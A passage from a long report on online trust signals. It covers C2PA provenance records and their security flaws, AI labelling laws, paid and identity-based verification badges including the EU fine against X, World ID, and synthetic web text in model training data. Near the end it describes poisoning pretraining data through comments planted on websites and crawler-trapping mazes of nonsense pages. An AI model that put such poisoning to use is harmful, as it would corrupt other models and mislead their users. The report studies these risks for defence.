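The pattern of failures suggests that incompatible formats cause much of the problem. IPTC explains that OpenAI and Google declare AI use inside a signed record, while Meta declares it in an unsigned metadata field. LinkedIn read the signed records and ignored the unsigned field, so it caught everything from Google and OpenAI and nothing from Meta. Instagram apparently did the reverse. Pinterest checked both but could not interpret Google's more complex records. Each of the two best platforms therefore missed one of the three companies, which roughly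 matches a score of 67%.

Such problems are easier to fix than the problem of uncooperative senders. IPTC's managing director, Brendan Quinn, told Indicator that platforms had the talent to implement the standard "tomorrow" and lacked only the will. But according to Rubinlake's *Digital Provenance*, only three of nine major platforms accepted signed files automatically in a June 2026 test. On the other six, the obstacles were file limits, moderation procedures or older publishing systems that strip metadata.

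TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026. C2PA (2026) announced that the company had labelled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated, using signed records, watermarks and creators' declarations. That count does not measure the share of AI content TikTok catches. In Indicator's test four months earlier, TikTok missed about two thirds of the AI content.

### How labels change belief

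A label can improve readers' judgment only if they draw the right conclusion from it. IPTC cites a study of 6,000 people in the United States, Britain and Norway, *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries*. The increase in trust reported in its title is good news for publishers, but it doesn't show that readers got better at telling genuine pictures from fakes, because a badge that made people believe every picture beside it, including staged or miscaptioned ones, would also raise trust. The same distinction came up in the experiments on teaching people about AI.

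When platforms label only some AI-generated pictures, readers may assume that the unlabelled ones are real. Suppose that half of the pictures in a feed are AI-generated and that the platform never labels a real one by mistake. On LinkedIn, with a third of the AI pictures unlabelled, a missing label would lower the chance that a picture is AI-generated from 50% to 25%. On Instagram, the chance would fall only to 46%. These figures overstate how much a missing label tells readers, because they come from tools whose makers cooperate. Someone who wants to deceive can pick a tool that leaves no mark, and the missing label then misleads readers who rely on it.

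Ziv (2026) makes this false reassurance his main objection in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, arguing that such tools could leave people worse off by making them too confident in content marked as genuine. A RAND commentary, *Overpromising on Digital Provenance and Security*, also warns against expecting too much of these systems, according to Rubinlake. C2PA replies that it has never offered a cure for misinformation and that provenance works alongside fact-checking and media literacy. Its documents support this, but a reader scrolling past a pin does not read them. Young and colleagues take the objection seriously and propose that platforms show the public only results they can verify with high confidence.

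Labels can also discredit genuine pictures. Young and colleagues call this a reversal attack when it is done deliberately. For example, an opponent of a protest could take an authentic photograph of the crowd, use an AI tool to alter a patch of sky, and post the result with its new AI label. People who see the label may then dismiss the whole scene, a liar's dividend that the platform would appear to endorse. Young and colleagues suggest that checking tools show where in the picture the edit was made, with a thumbnail of the original if possible.

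Phone makers can produce a milder version of this by accident. When PetaPixel examined Samsung's Galaxy S25, the phone attached records only to photographs that owners had edited with AI, so a record was a reason to distrust a picture and a missing one proved nothing.

### The labelling laws now in force

Governments have started to require the labelling that companies had promised. The European Union's AI Act gave AI providers until 2 August 2026 to begin making their output identifiable, according to *Claude AI watermarking is not definitive evidence, say SA experts* (Malinga, 2026). An accompanying code of practice recommends using signed metadata and a watermark together. California's AI Transparency Act also took effect in the summer of 2026. AI Frontiers' *AI Content Must Now Carry a Label*, whose author works for a company that sells provenance tools, says the European and Californian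 laws cover AI companies and camera makers. The required data cover where a file came from, which tools handled it, and what they changed. In March 2026, Indicator listed India, South Korea and Vietnam as also having labelling rules that were approved or about to begin.

Both of Indicator's audits came before the European and Californian rules took effect, so they provide a baseline but cannot show whether the rules work. The rules should help most with the format problems, since platforms and AI companies now have a legal reason to coordinate. They will do little about people who use tools outside their reach.

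Text is a harder case. Anthropic has signed the European code and announced in August that text from future Claude models would carry a hidden mark. Techdirt explains that such a mark works by making the model slightly more likely to choose certain words. Young and colleagues note that paraphrasing can remove any text watermark and that detection gets worse on short passages. Ordinary editing could therefore remove the mark from many of the web pages in the counts of AI writing.

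A text watermark also cannot show how much the model contributed. Techdirt objects that a label meaning only "some AI was used" groups a non-native speaker who had a letter corrected with someone who generated spam. South African experts whom Malinga interviewed worry about false claims of authorship for similar reasons. Even a perfectly reliable mark of AI involvement would reveal little about quality, as with writing style in the reports to curl.

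### Weaknesses in the seal

The signatures use the same undisputed mathematics as online banking, but there is disagreement about how C2PA applies it. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) concluded that the standard fails to achieve its own security goals. They describe their work as the first comprehensive independent security analysis of the standard. One of the researchers works at the US National Security Agency.

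Their clearest case concerns a Nikon Z6 III. Adam Horshack showed how to make the camera sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's checking tool still reported the image's signature as valid, while Verifieddit, another approved tool, reported it as invalid. Neither tool mentioned the revocation, because C2PA makes checking for it optional.

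The researchers also changed the location data in a photograph from a Pixel 10 Pro without breaking its signature. The standard lets a device leave some parts of a file unprotected, and Google had put the location in one of those parts. In other tests they replaced the timestamp on a signed picture, which was possible because nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp.

Signed records can fail with age even when nobody attacks them. An image from a pilot programme by Arizona's Secretary of State passed verification in January 2025 and failed it a year later, although the file had not changed. American law requires election records to be kept for 22 months.

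IPTC replies that the problems belonged to early versions and that recent ones have fixed them, for instance by requiring secure timestamps. But requiring a timestamp doesn't help if an attacker can swap it. Golaszewski and colleagues analysed versions up to 2.4, from April 2026. They credit version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro with adopting some of their suggestions but found that 2.4 addressed none of their concerns. Young and colleagues point to another improvement in version 2.3, which grades signing certificates by the security of the device, so checking tools can treat weakly protected cameras with more caution.

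A record still has some value, because forging one takes more skill than writing a false caption. Golaszewski and colleagues call the idea promising but advise against relying on it yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence, where a trustworthy record would matter most.

### Privacy and cost

Two of the weaknesses come from attempts to protect privacy. C2PA made revocation checks optional because a checking program has to ask the certificate's issuer, which could reveal what someone is looking at. It also allowed unprotected regions so that people could later remove location data. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that there are safer ways to achieve both goals, such as a downloadable list of revoked certificates.

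The larger privacy concern is that a record can identify the person who made the media. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) retells a scenario from *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* by WITNESS, a human rights organisation that generally supports transparency rules. In the scenario, a documentary filmmaker uses editing software that supports C2PA because her distributors demand it. She entered her name, email address and country when she installed the software. Later she films evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to pass it to reporters anonymously, but the file could lead back to her.

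C2PA responds that using the standard is voluntary, that its core specification does not cover personal identity, and that people can redact sensitive details. The filmmaker's case weakens the claim that use is voluntary, because her distributors had made the choice for her. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* finds that users cannot redact every type of assertion. In its own study of possible harms, C2PA concedes that redacted information may still be accessible in some cases and that governments could misuse the system.

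IPTC also admits that many tools do not yet handle redaction well. It advises publishers to strip every existing record before publication and sign a new one that contains only what they are willing to confirm. This protects the source but discards the camera's signature. Readers then rely on the newspaper's word that the footage is genuine, much as they did before C2PA existed.

Cost is a smaller obstacle for companies than for individuals. C2PA answers the concern that only large organisations can afford the standard by noting that it is free to use and that open-source software exists. A certificate confirming a publisher's identity costs from hundreds to a few thousand dollars a year, and IPTC expects most of the expense to come from adding signing to a newsroom's systems. The fee would matter little to a large broadcaster but might matter to a local news site run by two people. A freelancer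 can sign pictures through a camera or editing program without buying a certificate, but the record would name the tool and not necessarily the freelancer.

The choice between anonymity and verification is hardest for a witness who films a crime on a phone. Paul Reinitz, a consultant, writes in IPTC's guide, "You can't have both complete anonymity and verified authenticity." He suggests that the witness privately prove their identity to a news organisation, which then signs the video. Anyone can still post footage without a record, and at current levels of adoption a missing record is not a good reason to doubt the footage. If records became common enough for their absence to raise doubts, an anonymous witness would need an established publisher's help to be believed.

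## Verified accounts: paid badges, identity checks and proof of personhood

A signed record can show where a picture came from, but many social media posts are plain text from strangers, so platforms put badges beside some names. A badge is a trust signal about an account, and its meaning depends on what someone checked before issuing it. It may show that the holder paid, that the name is real, that an employer or publisher confirms a connection to the holder, or that the account belongs to one human being, but it does not show that a post is true.

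| Badge | What someone checks | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2009 to 2022 | Identity, authenticity and public prominence | The account belongs to the well-known person it names |
| X Premium | Payment, a phone number and a brief look for impersonation | Someone paid, and X noticed no impersonation |
| Meta Verified | Payment and a government photo ID | The holder has an ID in that name |
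| LinkedIn | An ID document or a work email address | The name is real, or the person can use that employer's email |
| Bluesky domain name | Control of a web address | The account belongs to whoever runs that website |
| Bluesky trusted verifier | Whatever the verifying organisation knows | A named organisation vouches for the account |
| World ID | The irises of both eyes | One person enrolled once, under no name |

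### How Twitter's badge became a subscription

Twitter launched its blue checkmark in June 2009, after people had impersonated celebrities on the site. Applicants had to confirm their identity and show that they were notable. By 2022 about 420,000 accounts had the badge, few enough that it looked like a sign of approval. *What sets Verified Users apart?* (2019) describes how Twitter suspended requests after critics accused it of lending credibility to political extremists by verifying them.

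Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and called its old badge rules a "lords & peasants system". On 9 November the company began selling the badge for $7.99 a month, with much less scrutiny. Buyers posed as Donald Trump, the basketball player LeBron James and the drug company Eli Lilly, and the fake Eli Lilly account announced that insulin was free. Twitter stopped the sale after two days. It resumed sales on 12 December for accounts that were at least 90 days old and had a confirmed phone number. In April 2023 it began removing the badge from earlier holders who did not pay. Twitter became X that July and added an optional ID check in September.

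X says that people review every application. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) estimated from X's staff numbers that a review took 53 to 79 seconds on average, assuming reviewers worked 40 to 60 hours a week on nothing else. In about a minute, a reviewer can notice a stolen photograph of a famous footballer but can't establish whether an unknown account holder exists.

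### What a badge loses when anyone can buy it

In an invented example, 100 well-known people each have nine impostors, so a search for any of them brings up ten accounts. At first, 60 of the genuine accounts and 1% of the impostors have a badge. Then the platform starts selling badges, and 30% of the impostors get one.

| | Genuine accounts with a badge | Impostors with a badge | Likelihood ratio | Chance that an account with a badge is genuine |
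|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of impostors can get it | 60 of 100 | 9 of 900 | 60 | 87% |
| 30% of impostors can get it | 60 of 100 | 270 of 900 | 2 | 18% |
| The same, and half the genuine holders refuse to pay | 30 of 100 | 270 of 900 | 1 | 10% |

In the last row the badge doesn't help readers, because they would also be right 10% of the time if they picked one of the ten accounts at random. Real account holders who refuse the badge matter as much as impostors who get it, and some holders refused when X started charging them for a badge they had been given for free.

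A fee of $8 a month deters some abuse, because it isn't worth paying for an account that earns a spammer 50 cents a month. But a fake airline help desk that takes $200 from one customer has covered the fee for two years. The fee doesn't meet Spence's condition for a useful signal, since honest and dishonest buyers pay the same price and the dishonest ones may earn more from the purchase. A former Twitter employee told the Commission much the same, adding that governments running manipulation campaigns would find $8 trivial.

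X also sold visibility with the badge. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) found that the code X released in 2023 multiplied a badge holder's ranking score by 4 for followers and by 2 for everyone else. For non-followers, a paying account's post could therefore rank above an unpaid account's post that scored almost twice as high before the multiplier. Verification is still an input to the ranking model, but the released code does not show how much weight it has or whether it raises a post's score.

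### Why the European Commission fined X

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Of that, €45 million was for the paid badge, and the rest was for X's advertising archive and its treatment of researchers. At the badge's launch price, €45 million is about a year's subscription fees from 540,000 people.

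Article 25(1) of the Digital Services Act forbids platforms to design an interface that deceives users or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. It does not require platforms to verify anyone, as Poland's communications regulator, UKE, points out in *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025). X broke the rule by suggesting that it had verified accounts. It had ended Twitter's checks but kept the checkmark and the words "This account is verified". Users had to click three times from the timeline to find an explanation of the new meaning.

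To support this, the European Commission pointed out that Facebook and Instagram also sell a badge but require a photo ID, so users had reason to expect a similar check on X. It also cited warnings of confusion from Twitter's staff before the 2022 launch, and X's later admission in its own risk assessment that some users might think it had verified a subscriber's identity. The Commission added that X earned subscription income from the misunderstanding. X also moved subscribers' replies up the page without telling readers that the subscribers had paid for this. In 2023 France's campaign-finance regulator barred candidates from using that boost in the six months before an election, because it amounted to undisclosed advertising.

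One of X's ten objections was that press coverage and its help pages had made the change widely known, and Germany's regulator had said something similar in a preliminary assessment. The Commission replied that the coverage was mostly in English and had faded by early 2024, while X had more than 100 million users in the EU, which has 24 official languages. X had also displayed a banner about its policy for four months in 2025, but the Commission did not consider this enough.

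X's objection to the evidence was stronger. The Commission did not test what European users believed, and relied partly on a small American survey from around the time of the change. The Commission answered that calling unverified accounts verified is obviously deceptive, so no consumer test was needed. X was in a weak position to complain, since it told the Commission that it had done no research of its own.

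X also argued that its policy was meant to reduce fake accounts. The Commission said that such a reduction might be "reasonable and even desirable" but was irrelevant to the case because the label claimed certainty. The legal test is therefore whether the words beside the badge are accurate. A badge with a likelihood ratio of 2 would be lawful under an accurate label, even if it helped readers very little.

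### The appeal and the changes on X

On 16 February 2026 Musk, X and its parent company xAI Holdings each appealed to the EU's General Court, according to Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA*. A court notice, EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026), lists xAI's eight arguments. The argument about the badge is that the Commission stretched "free and informed decisions" to cover users' general impressions of a service. If the court agrees, a misleading badge would break Article 25 only when it affected a specific choice. Most of the other arguments concern liability, procedure and the size of the fine, so X could win without any ruling on what platforms may claim through a badge.

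Cook and Chan (2026) reported in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the US Justice Department applied on 24 September to support X's challenge and accused the Commission of overreach. The Commission said it would defend the fine. The case was then still pending.

X has changed the badge despite its appeal. It proposed changes in March, according to AFP's *X offers changes to blue checkmarks to EU* (2026). By mid-July it had relabelled "verified" accounts as "premium", according to AFP's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026). The plan that the Commission accepted that month does not settle the badge dispute. The Commission's announcement, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), mentions only the advertising archive and researchers' access to data.

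The new label meets one of the Commission's four demands, that X stop calling accounts verified without a reliable check. Another demand was that X end misleading amplification of accounts with the badge. In *Renting credibility*, a post for the European consumer organisation BEUC, Samyn and Rossetti (2026) argue that clearer wording is not enough and that X should change how its algorithm treats the checkmark. They also object that the badge still looks as it did on Twitter. Readers who learned its meaning before 2022 have to click and notice the word "premium" to see that it has changed.

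### Whether badges change what readers believe

Many people misread X's badge, but there is less evidence that it makes them believe individual posts. For *Account Verification on Social Media* (2023), Xiao, Wang and colleagues surveyed 299 Americans soon after Twitter began selling the badge. More than half thought a blue check still required proof of identity. Older people and those with weaker digital skills may have been slightly more likely to make this mistake. The margin of error is about six percentage points, and the survey can't show what users believe several years later.

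X told the Commission that it had ignored a 2019 study in X's favour, *Does Being Verified Make You More Credible?* by Tavish Vaidya and colleagues. The researchers showed tweets from unfamiliar accounts, with and without the badge, to 748 people in one online experiment and 2,041 in another a year later. The badge had no significant effect on whether people would share a tweet or act on it. Most participants could tell the difference between an authentic account and a credible claim.

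The Commission called this study irrelevant because its case was about who runs an account, not whether posts are true. That is right in law, but the result still matters for trust signals. It suggests that the badge mainly helped readers pick out the real account among several with the same name, and did little to make a stranger's claims more credible. If so, selling the badge did most harm where readers were looking for a particular person or company. In one case the Commission cites, a travel company's customer complained on X about a missing refund, and a fake account with a badge replied in the company's name and tried to defraud users.

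Nobody has published a reliable rate of fraud among badge holders before and after the change. The closest evidence comes from Xiao and colleagues, who also recorded the status of 2.85 million accounts just before the change and again about two months later. Accounts that promoted cryptocurrencies were disproportionately likely to gain the badge. Promoting a cryptocurrency is not in itself fraud, but the researchers interpreted the pattern as a sign that some buyers were exploiting the public's misunderstanding of the badge. An independent researcher also published six analyses of fraud by accounts with badges between May 2023 and May 2024. These show that abuse continued after the 2022 impersonations, but not how common it was.

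### Checking an ID, an employer or a web address

Meta's paid badge shows that a company can sell verification and still keep it useful as a trust signal. Meta Verified began in February 2023, three months after Twitter started selling badges, and dropped the requirement that holders be notable. But buyers must submit a government photo ID, so impostors need a forged document as well as a credit card. This keeps the share of impostors who can get the badge much closer to the 1% in the example than to the 30%.

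Forging a document has become easier too. In February 2024, 404 Media bought a realistic picture of a fake ID online for $15 and used it to pass a cryptocurrency exchange's identity check. A passport's chip is much harder to fake, because the issuing state digitally signs the data on it.

LinkedIn does not charge for verification. Depending on the country, members can prove their name through an outside company that compares an identity document with a selfie and, in many places, reads the passport chip. They can also confirm their workplace by entering a code sent to their work email address. The profile shows which checks the member passed. LinkedIn reported in April 2025 that more than 80 million members had verified something about themselves. The workplace check proves only that the member could read that mailbox at the time, and neither check covers the rest of the CV.

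Bluesky, a smaller rival of X, lets people use a web address as their username. The owner adds a line of text containing the account's permanent identifier to the domain's settings, which Bluesky then checks. Only someone who controls a newspaper's domain can create a name that ends in it. Bluesky counted more than 270,000 accounts with such names in April 2025. The method requires no identity document, but readers have to know the right address. A scammer can register an address that differs by a hyphen, and an old domain can change hands, as CGS.org did.

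In the same month Bluesky added blue checks. Bluesky issues some itself, and organisations it has chosen as trusted verifiers issue the others. *The New York Times*, for example, can verify its own journalists, and a reader who taps the check sees who issued it. The badge is therefore a small credentialed channel. It tells a reader more than X's does because it names the party whose reputation is at stake, but a freelancer unknown to any of the trusted verifiers has to rely on Bluesky's own judgment.

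### Proving that an account belongs to one human

Putting names on accounts does not stop one person from running a thousand of them, which AI makes easier because every account can now hold a fluent conversation. Proof of personhood is evidence that an account belongs to one real human, with or without revealing who. The largest scheme is World ID, part of a project that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded in 2019.

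1. A person looks into the Orb, a metal sphere with cameras that photograph the face and irises.
2. Software turns the iris pattern into a code and compares it with the codes of everyone already enrolled. If it finds a match, it refuses to issue a second ID.
3. The person's phone stores a secret key for the new ID.
4. When an app asks for proof, the phone performs a calculation called a zero-knowledge proof. This shows that the phone holds a valid key without revealing which one.
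5. The phone also sends a code that stays the same in that app and differs in every other. A dating app can spot a second account from the same ID, but cannot connect the user with an account elsewhere.

About 17.9 million people had signed up with World by April 2026, by the company's count, including roughly 1.1 million in North America (Axios, *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services*, 2026). *Gazing Into Sam Altman's Orb Now Proves You're Human on Tinder* puts the total a year earlier at 12 million. Tinder, which had tried World's badge in Japan, began offering it in other countries in April 2026. Fortune (2026) lists Zoom and Docusign among the companies that support parts of the system. Mahasenan (2026), in *World ID Expands With Tinder, Zoom Features*, adds Reddit and two games companies, and reports that World plans to charge the apps that use it.

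Fewer than one in 300 North Americans therefore has a World ID. For now, people can infer almost nothing from a missing World ID, as with missing Content Credentials. Tinder could not require a World ID without turning away nearly all its customers.

A World ID badge doesn't guarantee that the verified person controls the account or writes its posts. People receive cryptocurrency for enrolling, and DL News has reported that hustlers exploited homeless people to game the scanning stations. An ID obtained this way belongs to a real person, but someone else controls the account. World's April upgrade tries to confirm that the same person is present each time the ID is used. But the company also offers AgentKit, which lets verified people delegate their ID to AI systems that act for them. In that case, the badge means that a human is responsible for the account, though a model may have written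 everything it posts.

### What the checks cost their users

The main argument for stronger checks is that businesses are losing money without them. Fortune describes airlines and ticket sellers fighting automated resale, banks facing more convincing identity fraud and retailers struggling with fake reviews. Limiting each person to one account would help with all of these, even if no one learned the person's name.

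But every check creates a collection of sensitive data. In June 2024, 404 Media reported that Au10tix, which X had hired to check IDs, had left login details exposed online for more than a year, giving access to users' identity documents. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord disclosed that attackers might have obtained ID photographs of about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them to prove their age. A person can replace a stolen driving licence but not an iris. World says that it deletes the Orb's pictures and splits the iris codes among separate institutions. But regulators in Kenya and Spain ordered it to stop collecting scans, and Brazil barred it from paying people for them.

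Checks also shut people out. The World Bank estimates that about 800 million people have no official proof of identity. Others have documents in a name they no longer use, or live far from the nearest Orb. These people lose nothing while a badge is optional and rare, but they become less visible if platforms rank accounts with badges higher, and they cannot post at all if posting requires one.

Anonymity is harder to weigh, because the old Twitter badge and the ID checks protect readers by excluding it. The European Commission acknowledged that anonymity lets dissenting voices speak freely, but objected to X calling anonymous subscribers verified. Both positions are reasonable, since an activist can post without a badge, and readers who cannot learn who is speaking should not see a label implying that someone has checked. Zero-knowledge proofs offer a compromise, though the activist has to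 trust that the system works as described. Where police watch the scanning station, visiting it may itself be incriminating.

### Revenue first, AI later

AI did not cause the best-known collapse of a verification badge, Twitter's. Twitter began selling its checkmark three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the change brought in subscription revenue. Musk made the AI argument later, in March 2023, when he called paid verification the only realistic defence against swarms of AI bots. Meta's paid badge followed the same business model. LinkedIn's and Bluesky's checks address impersonation, which was already a familiar problem in 2009, though AI-generated profile photos and messages have made it easier.

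Age-check laws have made ID checks and face scans routine for millions of people, but the results go to the platforms, and readers see no badge. Britain has required pornography sites, and platforms that carry some other harmful material, to check ages since July 2025. Australia has barred under-16s from accounts on major platforms since December 2025.

World ID is the scheme that AI has influenced most. Its founders designed it for an internet full of capable AI agents, and its partners adopted it when those agents arrived. Reddit would be the best test of whether AI narrows access, because its users write under pseudonyms and people go there to read about their personal experiences. Reddit's chief operating officer, Jen Wong, has suggested that some form of "proof of human" check may become inevitable, according to Fortune.

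## The web as training data for future models

AI developers also have to judge pages written by strangers, billions at a time. They train language models largely on text from the open web, much of it from Common Crawl. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of Common Crawl pages contained AI text in August 2026. If such text makes new models worse, the web loses value to some of its largest users, who may turn to licensed or private collections instead. Website owners can also refuse to let developers copy their pages.

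### How a model loses the rare cases

Model collapse is a loss of quality or diversity in models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models.

1. A developer trains a model on text that people wrote. The model learns roughly how often each word, phrase and idea occurs.
2. The model generates new text. Some rare things turn up less often than they should, and some don't turn up at all.
3. The developer trains a second model on the generated text alone. It can't learn anything that is missing from that text.
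4. The second model generates the text for a third, and more rare cases drop out with every round.

A bell curve gives the simplest example. Someone takes 100 measurements from a bell curve and fits a new curve to them by calculating their average and their variance (the average squared distance from that average). They draw 100 new measurements from the fitted curve, throw the old ones away and repeat. The fitted curve is slightly too narrow on average, because measurements lie closer to their own average than to the true one:

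expected variance after a round = (1 − 1/100) × variance before it

Each round therefore multiplies the expected variance by 0.99, leaving about 37% of it after 100 rounds. At the start, about one draw in 22 fell more than two standard deviations from the centre (the standard deviation is the square root of the variance). If the narrower curve had the same centre, about one in 1,000 would fall that far out. The centre also drifts, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation over the 100 rounds.

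The 37% is an average over many repetitions, pulled up by a few runs that keep much more of the variance. Most runs do worse, and half end with less than about 13% of the original variance. Dividing by 99 instead of 100, the usual correction when calculating variance, keeps the average constant, but the variance in the median run still falls to about 36%. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that single runs matter more than averages because a developer trains only one series of models. In its example, diversity vanishes with probability one.

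Shumailov and colleagues made the idea famous with a 2024 paper in *Nature*. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment from an earlier version of that paper, in which Shumailov's team repeatedly trained a small language model on its own output. The model's error in predicting real text rose at first, then levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model. Even in this extreme case, the model got clearly worse but did not become useless.

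### Keeping the old data

Schaeffer and colleagues object that existing web pages remain available after a model is trained. Synthetic pages are added to the human ones, and a developer can train on both. In 2024 Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed experimentally that a model's error stays bounded when data accumulates this way, and others later proved it for simple models.

The bell curve shows why. Suppose each new curve is fitted to the original 100 measurements and to every batch generated since. In round *t*, only one batch in *t* is new, so later mistakes count for less and less:

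expected variance after round *t* = (1 − 1/(100 × *t*²)) × variance before it

| Rounds | Variance left if new data replace old | Typical drift of the centre | Variance left if new data join old | Typical drift of the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.31 | 98% | 0.12 |
| 100 | 37% | 0.80 | 98% | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | Less than 0.01% | 1.00 | 98% | 0.13 |

The drift is in units of the original standard deviation. After 100 rounds, only 1% of the accumulated measurements are real, and the curve has hardly changed.

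Adding 9,900 generated measurements to the 100 real ones increases the error in the estimated centre from about 0.10 to 0.13. Adding 9,900 real ones instead would have cut it to 0.01. In this example, synthetic data harm a developer mainly by displacing human data, and that loss can be large.

Much of the dispute over model collapse is about which comparison to make. In 2024, Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether error grows without limit, while Dohmatob and colleagues asked whether a model does worse than one trained only on real data. Dohmatob's team found harm when as little as 1% of the data was synthetic. Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers. When an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then stopped rising, one team called it collapse and another disagreed.

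Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that synthetic pages are unlikely to ruin future models. Two of them co-wrote the work on accumulation, so they are defending their own result. They also calculate that, with web-scale data, it would take trillions of models for everything to collapse into a single outcome. But rare items disappear much sooner. A phrase that occurs only once has a better than one-in-three chance of being absent from a generated collection of the same size, however large the collection is. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that some rare material will be lost and that this will harm minority groups more, but say nobody knows how much will be lost or how quickly.

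Some of the guarantees also require that growth in the output of AI text does not accelerate, but growth in its share of the web has recently been accelerating. Developers also usually train on a sample of the available data. In that case error seems to stabilise, but Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no proof that it does.

### Tests on realistic mixtures

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 language models on different mixtures of human and synthetic text for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). The models had up to 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and the largest training sets had 200 billion tokens (word pieces). The two kinds of synthetic text were web pages that a small model had rewritten and textbooks that it had composed from keywords.

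With large amounts of data, models trained on one third rewritten pages and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. The best share of rewritten text was around 30%, and training only on rewritten pages was no better than training only on web text. Using a larger model for the rewriting did not improve the results, and it made them worse for one style of rewriting. Training only on textbooks was clearly worse than training on web text, and a mixture with two thirds textbooks also did worse. A mixture with one third textbooks helped once the collection passed about 20 billion tokens.

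The difference probably arises because a rewritten page still contains what a person knew, in a tidier form, while a generated textbook contains only what the model had already learned, like the new measurements drawn from the fitted curve.

Two other studies support the view that moderate amounts of synthetic data do little harm. In *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025), models trained with up to 20% synthetic data stayed within 3% of the baseline, and larger models tolerated about twice as much as smaller ones. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) found that adding original web text to synthetic text always worked better than using synthetic text alone.

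These results are encouraging for developers who deliberately generate text for training. They are weaker evidence about the web, where people publish AI pages to sell things or attract visitors, without selecting the text for its value as training data. Kang and colleagues also tested only one round of training, with models far smaller than the leading ones.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) is more pessimistic about repeated training, concluding that collapse typically appears within a few rounds when each round includes too little fresh human data. The optimists also think human data matters. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) cites their 2025 proof that keeping a fixed share of real data in every round bounds the damage. The web's value to developers therefore depends on how much new human text people publish and whether developers may copy it.

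### What developers feed their models

Outsiders know only part of what a model was trained on. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) points out that a developer that names Common Crawl as a source has not said which pages it kept or how it changed them.

The Korean company SK Telecom has disclosed more about its training data than most developers. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), it trained A.X K2 on about 8.2 trillion tokens of web text, code, scientific material, books and synthetic data. For this version, the company switched to more recent collections of English web text and code and generated new synthetic data with stronger models. SK Telecom evidently still found the recent web worth using, though one company's choice can't show what the leading laboratories do.

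Developers also filter web text, usually with programs that score how well written or educational a page is. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) questions how much this helps. Models above a certain size eventually did better when trained on a small, unfiltered pool of web text than on any of five filtered versions of it. But all the pages dated from before 2023, so the filters removed poor human writing and hardly any AI text.

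Older archives are another source of human text. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the leading laboratories have already collected large amounts of it, so they don't need to separate it from the AI-generated text now on the web. Archives can't cover future software or news, though, so developers still need new text. Some license it from publishers, and some pay people to write or grade examples, mostly for the later stages of training.

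### Whether progress settles the question

Language models have improved greatly since 2022, even as AI text has spread across the web. This is strong evidence against the forecast that polluted training data would soon make new models useless. It is weaker evidence that the pollution does no harm, because developers also changed many other things. Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens and its third on 15 trillion, and used far more computing power. More data, better methods and better filters could have offset any harm from worse web pages.

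The test has also been mild so far. At the growth rates Visokay and colleagues estimated, if a developer weighted all Common Crawl captures from January 2019 to August 2026 equally, only about 6% of the pages would contain AI text. Average test scores can also improve while a model gets worse at rare languages or obscure subjects, which is where collapse would start.

By one measure, the educational quality of web text has not declined. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) scored samples from FineWeb, a cleaned version of Common Crawl's English pages, for educational quality. On average, 8.3% passed the threshold before 2022 and 9.7% have since. But a language model assigned the scores based on content and presentation, so fluent AI pages may score well even if they are inaccurate.

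### Pages planted for the machines

Some people, sometimes in protest, publish false or meaningless pages for AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI developers. A tool called Nepenthes traps crawlers in a maze of linked pages filled with nonsense that a simple program generates word by word.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) traced one of these maze pages into FineWeb. Its text included the words "the Red Sox against the Dutch, was largely outside of the population". FineWeb's language filter correctly identified the page as English with 98.5% confidence, but that score doesn't measure quality. When the researchers reproduced FineWeb's cleaning process, 3% of the archived maze pages survived it. The crawl that contained this page had 34 captures from such mazes, so about one would be expected to survive at that rate.

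Other people want to change what a model says. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studied text that outsiders plant in website comments. About 5.5% of the archived pages that could carry planted comments passed the cleaning filters. That share is low, but publishing more comments costs almost nothing. A planted passage may not change the model's answers, especially among trillions of tokens of training data.

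Quality filters have much the same weakness as the students who preferred the official-looking medical site, because they judge a page mainly by how it reads. *Anti-AI in the Wild* recommends checking whether content is correct or where it came from. Checking the source would favour established publishers, so developers would move towards credentialed channels even if readers did not. Source checks would work less well against planted comments, which can appear on a respectable site under someone else's article.

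### Who turns the crawlers away

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to list the crawlers they don't want and the pages those crawlers should not visit. Compliance is voluntary, but two 2025 studies cited by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl followed these instructions.

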